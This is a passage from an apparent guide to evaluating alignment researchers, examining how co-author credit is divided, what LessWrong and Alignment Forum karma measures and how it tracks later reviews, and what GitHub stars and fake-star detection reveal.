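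The favourable evidence all comes from researchers with longer records. Hirsch's predictions for 50 physicists began 12 years into their publishing careers, and Koltun and Hafner considered only researchers with more than 50 papers in Scopus, or more than 30 in economics. Waltman and van Eck think citation statistics of any kind have only limited value for young scientists.

They also suggest that evaluators look directly at how a researcher's citations are spread across papers. This is easy when the researcher has five papers. A hiring manager can see all five citation counts at once, along with each paper's date and number of authors, and still have time to read the best one.

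## How should credit be divided on papers with many authors?

Citation databases normally credit every author of a paper with all of its citations, and the h-index uses these undivided counts. An evaluator who wants to divide the credit has to find out who did what, and usually starts with the author list.

### What the order of names means

On most machine-learning papers, the first author did the most hands-on work, and the last author is a senior researcher who supervised it. Authors who share first place mark their names with an asterisk and note that they contributed equally. *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026), a study of biomedical articles, found that about 38% of authors labeled as equal contributors were listed at or very near the front. A smaller group were listed near the end, where the label usually means shared senior authorship.

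Author order means different things in different fields. Shen and Barabási (2014) explain in *Collective credit allocation in science* that biologists give most of the credit to the first and last authors, some physicists list names in decreasing order of contribution, and experimental particle physicists list them alphabetically. Mathematicians often use alphabetical order too, so the first author of an alignment theory paper may not have contributed more than the others.

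Where authors do order names by contribution, the order is informative. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) estimated how much each author wrote in 411,808 papers by teams of up to eight, using LaTeX macros, which are typesetting shortcuts that researchers tend to reuse across papers. First authors wrote the most and contributions fell along the list, except that last authors in large teams wrote more than those in the middle. *Patterns of authors contribution in scientific manuscripts* (2016) used authors' own reports of their tasks and found that first authors did the most experimental work and last authors the least. People between fourth and second-to-last place differed little in how much they contributed, so their order was not very informative.

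More researchers are now listed between the first and last authors. According to *A Major Obstacle for NLP Research* (2022), papers at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had an average of 2.25 authors in 2000 and 4.65 in 2021.

### Author lists at AI companies

Company reports on large models often list authors in an order that doesn't reflect their contributions. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) names leads for parts of the project, including co-leads for alignment, and otherwise lists people alphabetically. OpenAI asks readers to cite the report under the company's name, but many reference tools will produce "Achiam et al." An unofficial directory, LLMpeople's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, links 280 people to the report.

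*Gemini* (2023), Google's first report on its Gemini models, defines a lead as someone responsible for a sub-team throughout the project, a core contributor as someone who had significant impact throughout, and a contributor as someone who was partially involved. Within each role, contributions count as equal and names appear in random order. This is better read as a decision not to rank colleagues than as a literal claim that hundreds of core contributors all did the same amount, which is implausible. At least two names appear among both the co-leads and the ordinary contributors, so counting entries slightly overstates the number of people.

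*Gemini 2.5* (2025) has 3,295 authors by Ars Technica's count, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. The machine-learning researcher David Ha noticed that the initials of the first 43 names spell out a message. Those people are listed first because of their initials, so a hiring manager should give no weight to first authorship of that report.

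An alphabetical list of contributors doesn't show who did the most, but one added sentence can identify who led the work. *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 core contributors alphabetically by given name, then adds that Kevin R. McKee, who is 20th on the list, led the research and the preparation of the report. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists its core contributors alphabetically by surname, so their positions are equally uninformative.

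### Dividing the credit for a 20-author paper

The InstructGPT paper, with its roughly 13,000 citations, has exactly 20 authors. The last two, Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe, led the team. The simplest rules divide the credit like this:

| Rule | First author | Second author | Tenth author | Last author | Citations credited to the last author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13,000 |
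| First author only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 650 |
| Harmonic counting | 27.8% | 13.9% | 2.8% | 1.4% | About 180 |

Full counting credits each author with all of a paper's citations, so 13,000 citations shared by 20 authors become 260,000. It also lets authors add a colleague who did almost nothing without reducing their own credit. Koltun and Hafner recount that Price, whose urn model explained how citations accumulate, wanted authors to divide credit equally unless there was evidence for some other split, partly to deter people from collecting full credit for shared work. The h-frac index follows this rule and matched scientific awards better than the h-index did. But equal shares give someone who joined for a week as much credit as someone who spent a year on the project.

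Harmonic counting assumes that the order of names reflects contribution. On a paper with $n$ authors, the author in position $k$ receives

$$\frac{1/k}{1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}}$$

so the second author gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. *Credit allocation based on journal impact factor and coauthorship contribution* (2016) reports that in data from medicine, psychology, chemistry and bibliometrics, harmonic shares explained nearly 97% of the variation in credit, compared with 40% for equal shares. None of those fields is machine learning.

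The formula's exact proportions are hard to defend, however well they fit. *Axiomatic Quantification of Co-authors' Relative Contributions* (2010) objects that there is no reason why the $k$-th author should have contributed $1/k$ as much as the first. On a two-author paper, the formula always gives 67% of the credit to one author and 33% to the other. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) considers this split a poor match for a student and an adviser, or for two equal partners.

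For alignment papers, the treatment of last authors is a bigger problem. Lowe would receive a twentieth of the first author's credit for a project he helped to lead. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes the same objection on behalf of group leaders, and a scheme by Aziz and Rozing that gives the most weight to the first and last authors. The weights in such schemes are also arbitrary. *The α-Index* (2026) compares several schemes on a six-author paper. The last author gets 6.8% of the credit under harmonic counting and 23% under a baseline that follows the first-and-last convention. The index it proposes cuts the 23% to 5.8% because it penalizes the long list of middle authors.

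Formulas based on author position don't work when the order doesn't reflect contribution. On the paper that McKee led, harmonic counting would give him 1.2% of the credit and give 24% to the person whose given name comes first in the alphabet. *Gemini 2.5* has 3,295 authors, and the one listed first because of an initial would get 11.5%. Before applying any of these rules, an evaluator should check the paper for a note on how the names were ordered.

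### Inferring credit from citations

Shen and Barabási ignore the order of names and look at which other papers researchers cite alongside the one in question. Their reasoning is that if people who cite a paper keep citing one author's other work on the topic, they probably see the paper as part of that author's research. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find every paper that cites the target paper.
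2. List everything those papers cite, and count how often each item appears together with the target. This count is its co-citation strength, $s_j$. The target is on the list too, with a strength equal to its own citation count.
3. Split each listed paper equally among its authors. The share of paper $j$ that goes to author $i$ of the target is $A_{ij}$, which is zero if that person did not write paper $j$.
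4. Add up each author's shares, weighted by co-citation strength, and rescale the results so that they sum to 100%.

In symbols, the credit of author $i$ before rescaling is

$$c_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,s_j$$

Suppose Ada and Ben write a paper together and it gets 10 citations. Six of the citing papers also cite a paper that Ada wrote alone, and two also cite one that Ben wrote with somebody else. Each of these citations is worth one point, split equally among the cited paper's authors. Ada and Ben get 5 points each from the joint paper, Ada gets 6 more from her solo paper, and Ben gets 1 more from his other paper. Ada therefore has 11 of their 17 points, or 65% of the credit, and Ben has 35%.

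Now suppose Ben is new to the field and has no other papers, while all 10 citing papers also cite three papers that Ada wrote alone. She has 35 points and he has 5, so his share falls to 12.5%, even if he had the idea, ran every experiment and wrote the paper.

Shen and Barabási tested the algorithm on 63 Nobel-winning papers with several authors, from physics, chemistry and medicine. They checked whether it gave the most credit to the laureate, or the top two shares to the laureates if a paper had two. It did so on 51 papers (81%), regardless of where the laureates appeared in the author list. Albert Fert, for example, was third of nine authors on a paper that won him a share of the 2007 physics prize. The algorithm gave him 24% of the credit and no other author more than 12%.

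This is impressive, but Nobel laureates are an easy case for this method. They have usually published a long series of papers on the prize-winning topic that both the committee and the citing authors know. The test shows that the algorithm can recover an existing reputation. Shen and Barabási acknowledge this when they say that the algorithm captures perceived rather than actual contribution.

The algorithm also makes mistakes. Steven Chu shared the 1997 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that included a 1985 paper with Arthur Ashkin, but the algorithm gives Ashkin 40% of the credit for that paper and Chu 24%. Ashkin had earlier papers on the underlying technique, and people kept citing them alongside the joint paper. When Shen and Barabási counted only co-cited papers from after 1985, Chu received more credit than Ashkin. A newcomer can therefore catch up by publishing more on the topic, but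 this takes years. For the two papers behind the 2011 physics prize, the algorithm gives the most credit to Alexei Filippenko, who co-authored both but wasn't the intellectual leader of either.

The pulsar case is more troubling. Jocelyn Bell was a graduate student when she spotted the signal, but the 1974 Nobel Prize went to her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and many scientists think she should have shared it. The algorithm gives Hewish 25% of the credit and Bell 18.9%, which is slightly less than the third author's share. Shen and Barabási interpret this as evidence that the committee agreed with the scientific community. The result is equally good evidence that the community can overlook a student, and that an algorithm built on citations will reproduce the mistake. Prizes also affect the algorithm's results, since most laureates' shares rose after they won.

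Shen and Barabási warn that young scientists will be at a disadvantage whatever they contributed, and most applicants for alignment jobs and grants are young. Forum posts make the problem worse, because someone who developed an idea in ten Alignment Forum posts before co-writing a paper on it would look like a newcomer to the topic if the database had not indexed the posts.

### What contribution statements add

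The direct alternative is for authors to state who did what. The most common format is CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which grew out of a 2012 workshop led by Harvard University and the Wellcome Trust. Two American standards bodies made it a formal standard in 2022, according to Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*. Its 14 roles are:

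- conceptualization, methodology, investigation, formal analysis and validation
- software, data curation, resources and visualization
- writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing it
- supervision, project administration and funding acquisition

The PLOS journals had asked for contribution statements since 2003, with only five main roles, and switched to CRediT in 2016, according to *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023). *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) cites an estimate that about 850,000 papers, or 22.5% of the 2024 publications with full text in one large database, included CRediT roles. It also says such statements are still uncommon in visualization and human-computer interaction research, so an evaluator cannot expect to find one on every computer science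 paper.

There is little evidence on how accurate contribution statements are, mainly because there is seldom an independent record to compare them with. *Beyond authorship* (2025), which looked for *PLOS ONE* authors whose contributions fell short of the criteria for authorship, notes that editors often struggle to verify what authors report. This kind of audit can catch people who admit to having done too little, but not people who claim work they didn't do. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* warns that authors can manipulate CRediT statements just as they can manipulate author lists. The first author may also hesitate to leave a box empty for the person who pays their salary.

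The timing of a contribution statement probably matters. *Transparency in authors’ contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication* argues that authors will record contributions more accurately when they finalise a manuscript than years later, when a promotion or prize depends on the answer. For machine-learning papers with public code, readers can partly check the statement against the repository's history, which shows who wrote which lines and when, but not who designed the experiment.

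Even an honest contribution statement leaves out much of what an employer wants to know. CRediT's conceptualization role covers ideas and the "formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims", according to *Documenting contributions to scholarly articles using CRediT and tenzing*, so the person who chose the problem and the person who later suggested narrowing it can both claim it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) includes a full matrix of roles for its 11 authors, but it credits several of them with conceptualization, including the first and the last, so a reader cannot tell whose idea the paper was.

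Contribution statements don't credit the person who talked the team out of a bad experiment. They may also omit ghost authors, researchers who contributed substantially but aren't on the author list.

### What to ask co-authors

Shen and Barabási recommend letters from co-authors alongside their algorithm, because these can give a very different picture. Hiring managers already collect references from collaborators, but a general request for an opinion tends to produce general praise. Questions about particular events are harder to answer vaguely:

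- Who first proposed the question, and what was the team working on before that?
- Which result or design choice would have been different without this person?
- When an experiment failed or a result looked wrong, who found out why?
- Who decided what to drop?
- If this person had left halfway through, who could have taken over, and how long would it have taken?

It helps to ask at least two co-authors separately, one senior and one junior, since a supervisor may not know who fixed the code and a junior colleague may not know who secured the computing time. A co-author who is a friend may exaggerate the person's contribution, and one who is applying for similar jobs may want the same credit. An evaluator can reduce competing claims by asking each co-author only about what the others did.

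If two accounts of who did what conflict, the applicant can explain the disputed part of the work in detail. Someone who made a design decision can usually say which alternatives the team considered and why it rejected them. Checking this takes about ten minutes.

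## What does forum karma measure, and does it agree with later judgement?

Many alignment researchers have written more forum posts than papers, and each post has a karma score that an evaluator can look up. The score depends on how many people saw the post as well as what they thought of it, and some people's votes count several times as much as others'.

### How votes become a score

In its FAQ, LessWrong encourages users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. A reader who follows this advice may upvote a thought-provoking post they believe is wrong, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean voters found the argument sound.

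One click casts a normal vote, and holding the button down casts a strong one. The value of each depends on the voter's own karma. The scale for LessWrong, on a page by jimrandomh and other contributors, is identical to the one in the EA Forum's *Vote strength*. These are some of its steps:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
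| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A user's karma is the total score of all their posts and comments. Votes from users with more karma count for more, so people who write popular posts gain more influence over the scores of other people's posts. But a strong vote from a user with 100,000 karma is only about twice as powerful as one from a user with 1,000.

A score alone doesn't show how many people voted. Andrew Critch's post on research areas, for example, had 206 karma. If nobody downvoted it, the score could have come from 206 new users or from 23 users with 10,000 karma each who all voted strongly. Hovering over a score on LessWrong shows the number of votes, which an evaluator should check before comparing two posts.

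Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, which LessWrong introduced as an experiment in 2022 and the EA Forum soon copied. *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree* explains that the votes were split because many people upvote only the comments they agree with, which gives a strong advantage to arguments for what readers already believe. Agreement votes don't affect anyone's karma or the order of comments. Posts don't have agreement votes, so a post's karma can still include votes from people who simply share its conclusion.

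### The Alignment Forum's own score

The Alignment Forum runs on the same database as LessWrong, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. An alignment post can therefore have two scores. According to *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, anyone with an account can affect the LessWrong score, but only votes from Alignment Forum members count towards the Alignment Forum score.

Membership of the AI Alignment Forum is hard to get. The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, says that about 50 to 100 members could post without review and that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. An administrator described the process as reading someone's comments and asking whether they would reliably deserve promotion to the forum.

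Voting is less demanding than peer review, though the same FAQ equates the two and describes votes as a "distributed rating of quality". A member can vote after reading only the first paragraph and without giving reasons, whereas a peer reviewer has to read the paper and explain their judgement. The Alignment Forum score is still better evidence of what alignment researchers think of a post than the LessWrong score, because its voters are much more likely to know the subject.

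The small number of voters has disadvantages too. One member's strong vote can change a post's score considerably, and many members work at the same few organisations as the people whose posts they vote on. Members also prefer some kinds of content to others. During the forum's testing, 34 early users rated how often they wanted to see each kind, on a scale where 5 meant a third of all posts. New theoretical alignment research scored 4.4 and new machine-learning research on alignment scored 4.2, but summaries and explanations of earlier research scored 3.7. A careful summary may therefore get less karma than a new idea of similar quality.

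### How karma decides what people see

LessWrong's front page ranks recent posts by balancing their karma against their age, using a formula taken from Hacker News, a technology news site. Posts with more karma stay near the top for longer, so more people see them and can vote for them. This is a form of cumulative advantage, which also affects citations.

Moderators also influence a post's audience. They decide whether it qualifies for the front page, which excludes posts about recent events by default. About three times a week they also "curate" a post, which LessWrong then emails to subscribers. In January 2025 there were over 30,000 subscribers, more than half of whom typically opened the emails. Curation can therefore bring a post many readers who might otherwise have missed it, and some of its later karma will result from the moderators' choice.

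The effect of audience size is easier to see if karma is split into three parts:

$$K = N \times v \times \bar{s}$$

Here $N$ is the number of readers, $v$ is the share of them who vote, and $\bar{s}$ is the average number of points per vote, with downvotes counted as negative. Suppose 2,000 people read an introduction to alignment, 5% of them vote, and the average vote is worth 1.8 points, so the post gets 180 karma. If 150 people read a post about a theorem, 20% of them vote, and the average vote is worth 4 points, that post gets only 120 karma, although its readers were more likely to vote and voted more strongly.

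A post's karma score also hides disagreement among voters. If every vote is worth one point, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same score as a post with 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

Comments have a similar problem with timing. A commenter on LessWrong's FAQ pointed out that early comments keep collecting votes because they are at the top, while good late ones go unnoticed. The commenter proposed ranking each comment by

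$$\frac{u+a}{w+b}$$

where $u$ is its upvotes, $w$ is the number of page views since it appeared, and $a/b$ is the average ratio of upvotes to views. Adding $a$ and $b$ keeps a comment with one upvote and two views from jumping to the top. With $a=5$ and $b=100$, an early comment with 30 upvotes from 1,000 views scores 0.032, and a late one with 4 upvotes from 40 views scores 0.064. Sorting by karma would put the early comment first, but this formula puts the late one first. An evaluator can't easily make the same correction for posts without knowing how many people viewed them.

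### Should experienced users' votes count for more?

The main argument for weighted votes is that they protect a forum when a post becomes popular elsewhere and many new people arrive to vote on it. One of LessWrong's developers says that on Reddit, where this happens often, the most upvoted posts in a community may have little to do with its subject. The developer thinks weighted voting makes LessWrong's scores more stable and easier to interpret. An answer on LessWrong's page about vote strength gives a similar reason, that rapid growth could swamp the site and its culture without weighted voting.

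*Revisiting the karma system* argues that weighting votes lets a few people decide which posts and comments others see, and that this worsens groupthink. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts on the EA Forum but already had a strong vote worth 5 points and close to 6. The effect is greatest on comments, which get so few votes that one or two strong votes can determine the score.

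A related worry is that weighting votes by karma compounds existing influence. An EA Forum user imagined two factions of 67 and 33 people, each of which upvotes only its own members. If all votes were equal, the larger faction's posts would get about twice as much karma as the smaller one's. If vote strength were proportional to karma, the larger faction's members would soon have votes twice as strong, so their posts would get four times as much karma, then eight times, and so on.

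The actual scale prevents most of this growth. When a user's karma doubles from 5,000 to 10,000, their strong vote rises only from 8 points to 9. If everyone in the two factions voted strongly, the larger faction's lead would grow from about 2.0 to 2.3. Weighting therefore adds little to the disadvantage that unpopular views would have even if all votes were equal.

How often people vote strongly may matter more than the scale. A user with 100 karma who votes strongly on everything gives 3 points each time, while one with 50,000 karma who only votes normally gives 2. Several users with powerful votes say they use strong votes less as they gain karma, because 10 points feels excessive on a comment that has only a few. Another checked six weeks of their own votes and found that they had voted strongly on 5–25% of posts but hardly any comments. They also said they often vote strongly during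 community controversies. If others do the same, strong votes will distort scores most during those controversies.

In LessWrong's review of posts from 2020, organisers compared the ranking from all voters with the ranking from experienced voters, those with at least 1,000 karma. The top ten were almost the same, partly because the experienced voters were in both groups. But all voters ranked a project that estimated people's risk of catching COVID first, while experienced voters preferred a draft report on AI timelines, which forecasts when very advanced AI might arrive. Alignment Forum voters also preferred the AI report, by a large margin. So weighting votes by karma may help technical posts about AI, at least on LessWrong.

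### What raises karma besides quality?

Posts that everyone can understand have an advantage in karma. Staff at the EA Forum noticed that the ten highest-karma posts of 2022 were all about the effective altruism community, although community posts received less than a third of all karma. They thought this was because specialists in different subjects vote on different technical posts, while everyone has an opinion about the community. A post about the forum's font could easily get more votes than one about a flaw in a clinical trial. In alignment, a post about the behaviour of a well-known AI company probably has a similar advantage over one about a new way to train interpretability tools.

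Well-known authors probably get more karma too, since readers recognise their names and may open their posts first. There is no good estimate of how large this effect is on these forums. An author's identity can also lower a post's karma. Users downvoted "Affordance Widths", a post in LessWrong's review of 2018, because of who wrote it, so its unusually low karma was a poor measure of its content.

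An author's karma also affects a post's starting score, because LessWrong automatically gives each new post its author's strong upvote. A post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9 points, compared with 1 for a complete newcomer.

Karma is hard to compare between older and newer posts. In the EA Forum discussion *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, one user wondered whether old posts had low scores because readers disliked them or because there were fewer readers. Another pointed out that the forum changed its voting system in late 2018. Before then every vote was worth one point, so an old comment with 13 votes often has exactly 13 karma. As far as that user knew, nobody had recalculated the old votes.

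Dividing a post's karma by the average for posts from the same month would correct for most of this, in the same way that field normalisation corrects citation counts. It wouldn't correct for differences between topics. A large controversy would also raise that month's average and make the month's other posts look weak.

### What does one early upvote do?

Early votes could matter if later readers take them as a sign of quality. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this in a randomised experiment on a news site where users post and rate comments. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments a positive vote, gave others a negative vote, and left the rest alone. Because the added votes were assigned by chance, differences in quality couldn't explain differences in the comments' later ratings.

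The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. If 5% of viewers would normally have upvoted it, this increase would raise the figure to 6.6%. The final ratings of these comments were also 25% higher on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning that a comment's rating depends partly on which votes happened to come first.

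False downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further downvotes, but other users added enough upvotes to cancel them out. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the effects to changed opinions, higher turnout and the site's general tendency to upvote. So part of the advantage came from people who would not otherwise have voted.

The effect in the experiment varied by subject, which makes it harder to apply to alignment posts. According to *How online ratings affect your judgment*, by MIT News, upvotes attracted more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, general news or "fun". A technical alignment post is probably more like a story about IT, so an early upvote may do little to attract more. Posts about AI policy or the conduct of AI companies are closer to politics and business, where the effect was clear.

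An average increase of 25% also isn't enough to explain why one post gets 200 karma and another gets 20. Forums that rank posts by karma may amplify early votes further, as happened in the song experiment when Salganik and colleagues put the most downloaded songs at the top. But early luck more plausibly explains a difference between 80 and 100 karma.

### The same post on two forums

Some authors publish a post on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, which makes it possible to compare two audiences' reactions to the same text. In 2025 an EA Forum user collected 189 such posts, sorted them into six categories and fitted a model that predicts LessWrong karma from EA Forum karma:

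$$K_{LW} = \beta_{\text{topic}} \times K_{EA}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ shows how much LessWrong karma a post on that topic gets for each point of EA Forum karma. These are the results for five of the categories:

| Topic | Posts | LessWrong karma per 100 on the EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety, hypothetical | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety, practical | 31 | 97 |
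| AI safety, factual | 32 | 81 |
| Other cause areas | 11 | 35 |

Among posts with 100 karma on the EA Forum, a hypothetical discussion of AI safety would be expected to get almost twice as much karma on LessWrong as a factual one. A difference in overall quality can't easily explain this, because each post had the same text on both forums. Readers of the two sites evidently value different kinds of work, so a hiring manager who compares candidates by LessWrong karma is partly comparing their topics.

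The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. The user decided how to categorise the posts, and some categories contain few posts. The data include only posts shared through the sites' own cross-posting tool, which authors may use mostly for posts they expect to do well on both sites. The model explained 59% of the variation in LessWrong karma, but it has no intercept, so it assumes that a post with no karma on one site would have none on the other. This makes the 59% hard to compare with the same statistic from a model with an intercept.

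### How does LessWrong judge old posts?

LessWrong's Annual Review lets users judge posts again at least a year after they appeared. Users nominate posts, review them and then vote. By then, they have had time to see whether an idea was useful or turned out to be wrong, so their votes should be a better guide to quality than karma from the first few days. The 2024 results show that few posts reach the vote.

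| Stage of the 2024 Review | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% |
| Got at least one review and a positive vote total | 196 | 4.1% |
| Chosen for display as the year's best | 50 | 1.0% |

The Review had 94 reviewers and 363 voters, but only 135 of the voters cast six or more votes. An alignment post may have missed the top 50 because it was worse than the posts that made it, or because few of the people who understood it took part. The Review provides no later judgement of the 86% of posts that nobody nominated.

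A few authors also do very well in the Review. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, took first place in the 2024 Review and had six posts in the top 50. He may have written several of the year's best posts. But karma voters and Review voters can both see authors' names, so a famous author could have an advantage in both votes.

### Does karma agree with the Review?

After the first Review, which covered posts from 2018, a LessWrong user compared the posts' karma with their Review vote totals. The correlation was 0.36 across about 75 posts. It rose to 0.43 without "Affordance Widths", which users had downvoted because of its author. If karma and votes were roughly jointly normal, a correlation of 0.43 would mean that, of any two posts, the one with more karma also did better in the Review about 64% of the time.

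With so few posts, the correlation is uncertain, and chance variation alone would make the first figure compatible with anything from about 0.14 to 0.54. The relationship also seemed to weaken above about 150 karma, where a higher score did little to predict how a post would do. One user suspected that the most popular posts had gained extra votes because they were already popular. But few posts scored that high, and range restriction would also weaken the relationship among the highest scores.

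The EA Forum held a similar Decade Review, in which users gave older posts between −9 and +9 points for how valuable they had been. *Karma Police* compared the results with karma rankings that the forum had adjusted for its growth and found a correlation of 0.47. The post's author considered this a passing grade for karma.

The method makes that figure hard to interpret. It used the top 150 posts in the Decade Review and the top 371 by karma. Over half of the 150 weren't among the 371, and the author gave each of them a karma rank of 1,000, whatever its real rank was. Assigning a different rank would have changed the correlation. The comparison also starts from posts that did well in the Review, so it can show that karma missed some valuable posts, but not how many high-karma posts readers later thought unimportant.

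A third comparison set karma against one researcher's estimates of the impact of eight prize-winning EA Forum posts. The correlation was 0.4, but with so few posts, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 30% of the time even if karma and impact were unrelated. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.9.

| Later judgement | Posts | Correlation with karma |
|---|---|---|
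| LessWrong Review of 2018 | About 75 | 0.36 |
| The same, without one outlier | About 74 | 0.43 |
| EA Forum Decade Review (rankings) | 150 | 0.47 |
| One researcher's impact estimates | 8 | 0.4 |

The agreement between these four numbers is weak evidence of a consistent finding, because two come from nearly the same data and one provides almost no evidence. None is specific to alignment. There appears to be no published correlation for Alignment Forum posts alone, or for LessWrong's later Reviews, although the 2024 results are public and someone could repeat the calculation. Until then, a moderate correlation in alignment is a reasonable guess.

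The EA Forum also asked users to mark the posts from 2023 that they had found most valuable. A staff member looked for underrated posts by dividing each post's number of marks by its karma raised to the power of 1.5, and several posts about AI safety were on the resulting list. But this formula favours posts with low karma. If marks were proportional to karma, so that no post was underrated, a post with a quarter of another's karma would still score twice as high. Some of the listed posts had only three marks. The list is useful for finding posts to read, but it is weak evidence that karma undervalues alignment research.

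### Why the correlations could be too high or too low

People can vote in a Review only on posts they know about, and they are more likely to know about posts with high karma. Those posts stayed on the front page longer when they were new, and moderators may have emailed some of them to subscribers. If two posts are equally good but ten times as many people read one of them, the more widely read post will probably get more karma at first and more votes in the Review. This makes karma look like a better predictor of quality than it is.

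The two sets of voters also overlap. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first Review. In the 2024 Review, LessWrong weighted each person's votes by their strong-vote power, so votes from someone with 10,000 karma counted nine times as much as a newcomer's. If the same experienced users liked a post when it appeared and still liked it a year later, karma and Review votes would agree even if everyone else thought the post was poor. Agreement between the two therefore partly measures how consistent those users are.

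Range restriction, by contrast, lowers the observed correlation, because nominated posts usually already have high karma. The effect could be large. If users nominated only the top 14% of posts by karma, and karma and later judgement were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.36 among the nominated posts would correspond to about 0.66 across all posts. Users don't nominate strictly by karma, so the correction is probably smaller.

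Noise in the Review also lowers the correlation. Many voters judge only a handful of posts, and a different few hundred voters might have produced a different ranking. The size of this noise is unknown because nobody has run two independent Reviews of the same posts, as NeurIPS did when it had two committees review the same papers.

These biases don't cancel out in any predictable way. A better test would take a random sample of alignment posts, including ones with low karma, and pay several specialists to read each one without seeing its score, author or comments. Some specialists would recognise the more famous posts anyway, but even 100 posts would give a clearer answer than the existing comparisons, because low-karma posts would get the same attention as popular ones.

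### Betting on a later verdict

Readers have to wait at least a year to learn how a Review will judge a new post. *Karma Police* proposes using prediction markets to get an estimate sooner. Traders on Manifold, a prediction-market site, would bet on how each post will do in the next EA Forum Review. The price would serve as a forecast, and the forum could rank posts by it instead of by karma. A trader who noticed that karma underrated a technical post could profit by betting on it early.

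*Karma Police* gives this idea 9 out of 10 for how close it would come to an ideal ranking. A simpler alternative, ranking posts by the votes of about 50 trusted users, gets 7. Both scores are personal judgements, not based on any trial.

A market can only forecast the Review's result, including the effects of fame and exposure. Traders who expect voters to favour a famous author would bet on that author's posts even if they thought them weak. The forecasts could also be self-fulfilling. If the forum moved high-priced posts to the top of the page, those posts would get more votes because more people would read and remember them.

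There may also be too few traders. LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, and most would attract hardly any bets. A trader who predicted that all of them would miss the top 50 would have been right 99% of the time without reading any, so a high success rate alone would not show that the market could identify good posts. A market is worth running only if its prices predict the Review better than the karma scores that readers can already see on the same day.

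## What do GitHub stars, downloads and reuse show?

Citations and karma can miss alignment researchers who mainly write software for others, such as a library for examining a model's internal activity or a framework for testing its behaviour. Evaluators therefore also look at numbers from GitHub and from package registries, the sites people install code from. The main registry for Python, the usual language for machine learning, is the Python Package Index (PyPI).

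The numbers differ in how much commitment they take, from least to most:

| Number | What it records | The least it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A computer fetched the package | Nothing, once someone has set up a script |
| Star | A user bookmarked the project | One click |
| Fork | A user made their own copy of the repository | One click, though changing the copy takes work |
| Dependency | Other software needs the code | A developer builds on the code and accepts that its bugs may break their own |
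| Reuse in a published study | Researchers relied on the code for a result | Researchers stake a finding on the code |

A person can download, star or fork a project without reading any of its code. Dependencies and reuse in studies are better evidence, but they are harder to count. Public records of dependencies miss private software, and finding out which studies used a tool usually requires reading their methods sections.

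### Why people star a project

For *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), Borges and Valente emailed the latest person to star each of 4,370 popular repositories and asked why. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% wanted to show appreciation and 51.1% wanted to find the project again later. Only 36.7% said they had used the project or were using it. Respondents could give several reasons.

Nonetheless, 73% of respondents said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project, and about a quarter of those said it strongly influenced their decision. One respondent noticed only whether a project had hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of stars. Finer differences in star counts probably aren't meaningful.

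Repositories also gain stars through publicity. One with the source code of the Apollo 11 guidance computer gained 19,270 stars in two weeks, presumably from people who did not intend to use the code.

Among the 5,000 most starred repositories, stars had a rank correlation of 0.56 with forks, 0.50 with the number of contributors and 0.44 with the number of commits (saved code changes). The sample included only popular projects, which probably lowered all three correlations. The correlation with age was only 0.05, but young projects had to gain stars unusually fast to get into the sample.

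Fork counts can be misleading too. One of the few repositories with more forks than stars was a tutorial on how to fork a repository. Another was the puzzle game 2048, which many people copied to make their own versions.

### Six million suspected fake stars

Merchants sell GitHub stars, often in batches of 50 or 100. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's public event records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns:

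- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and does nothing else on GitHub. The search counted these stars only if a repository had at least 50 of them.
- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same set of at least 10 repositories, and each repository gets stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

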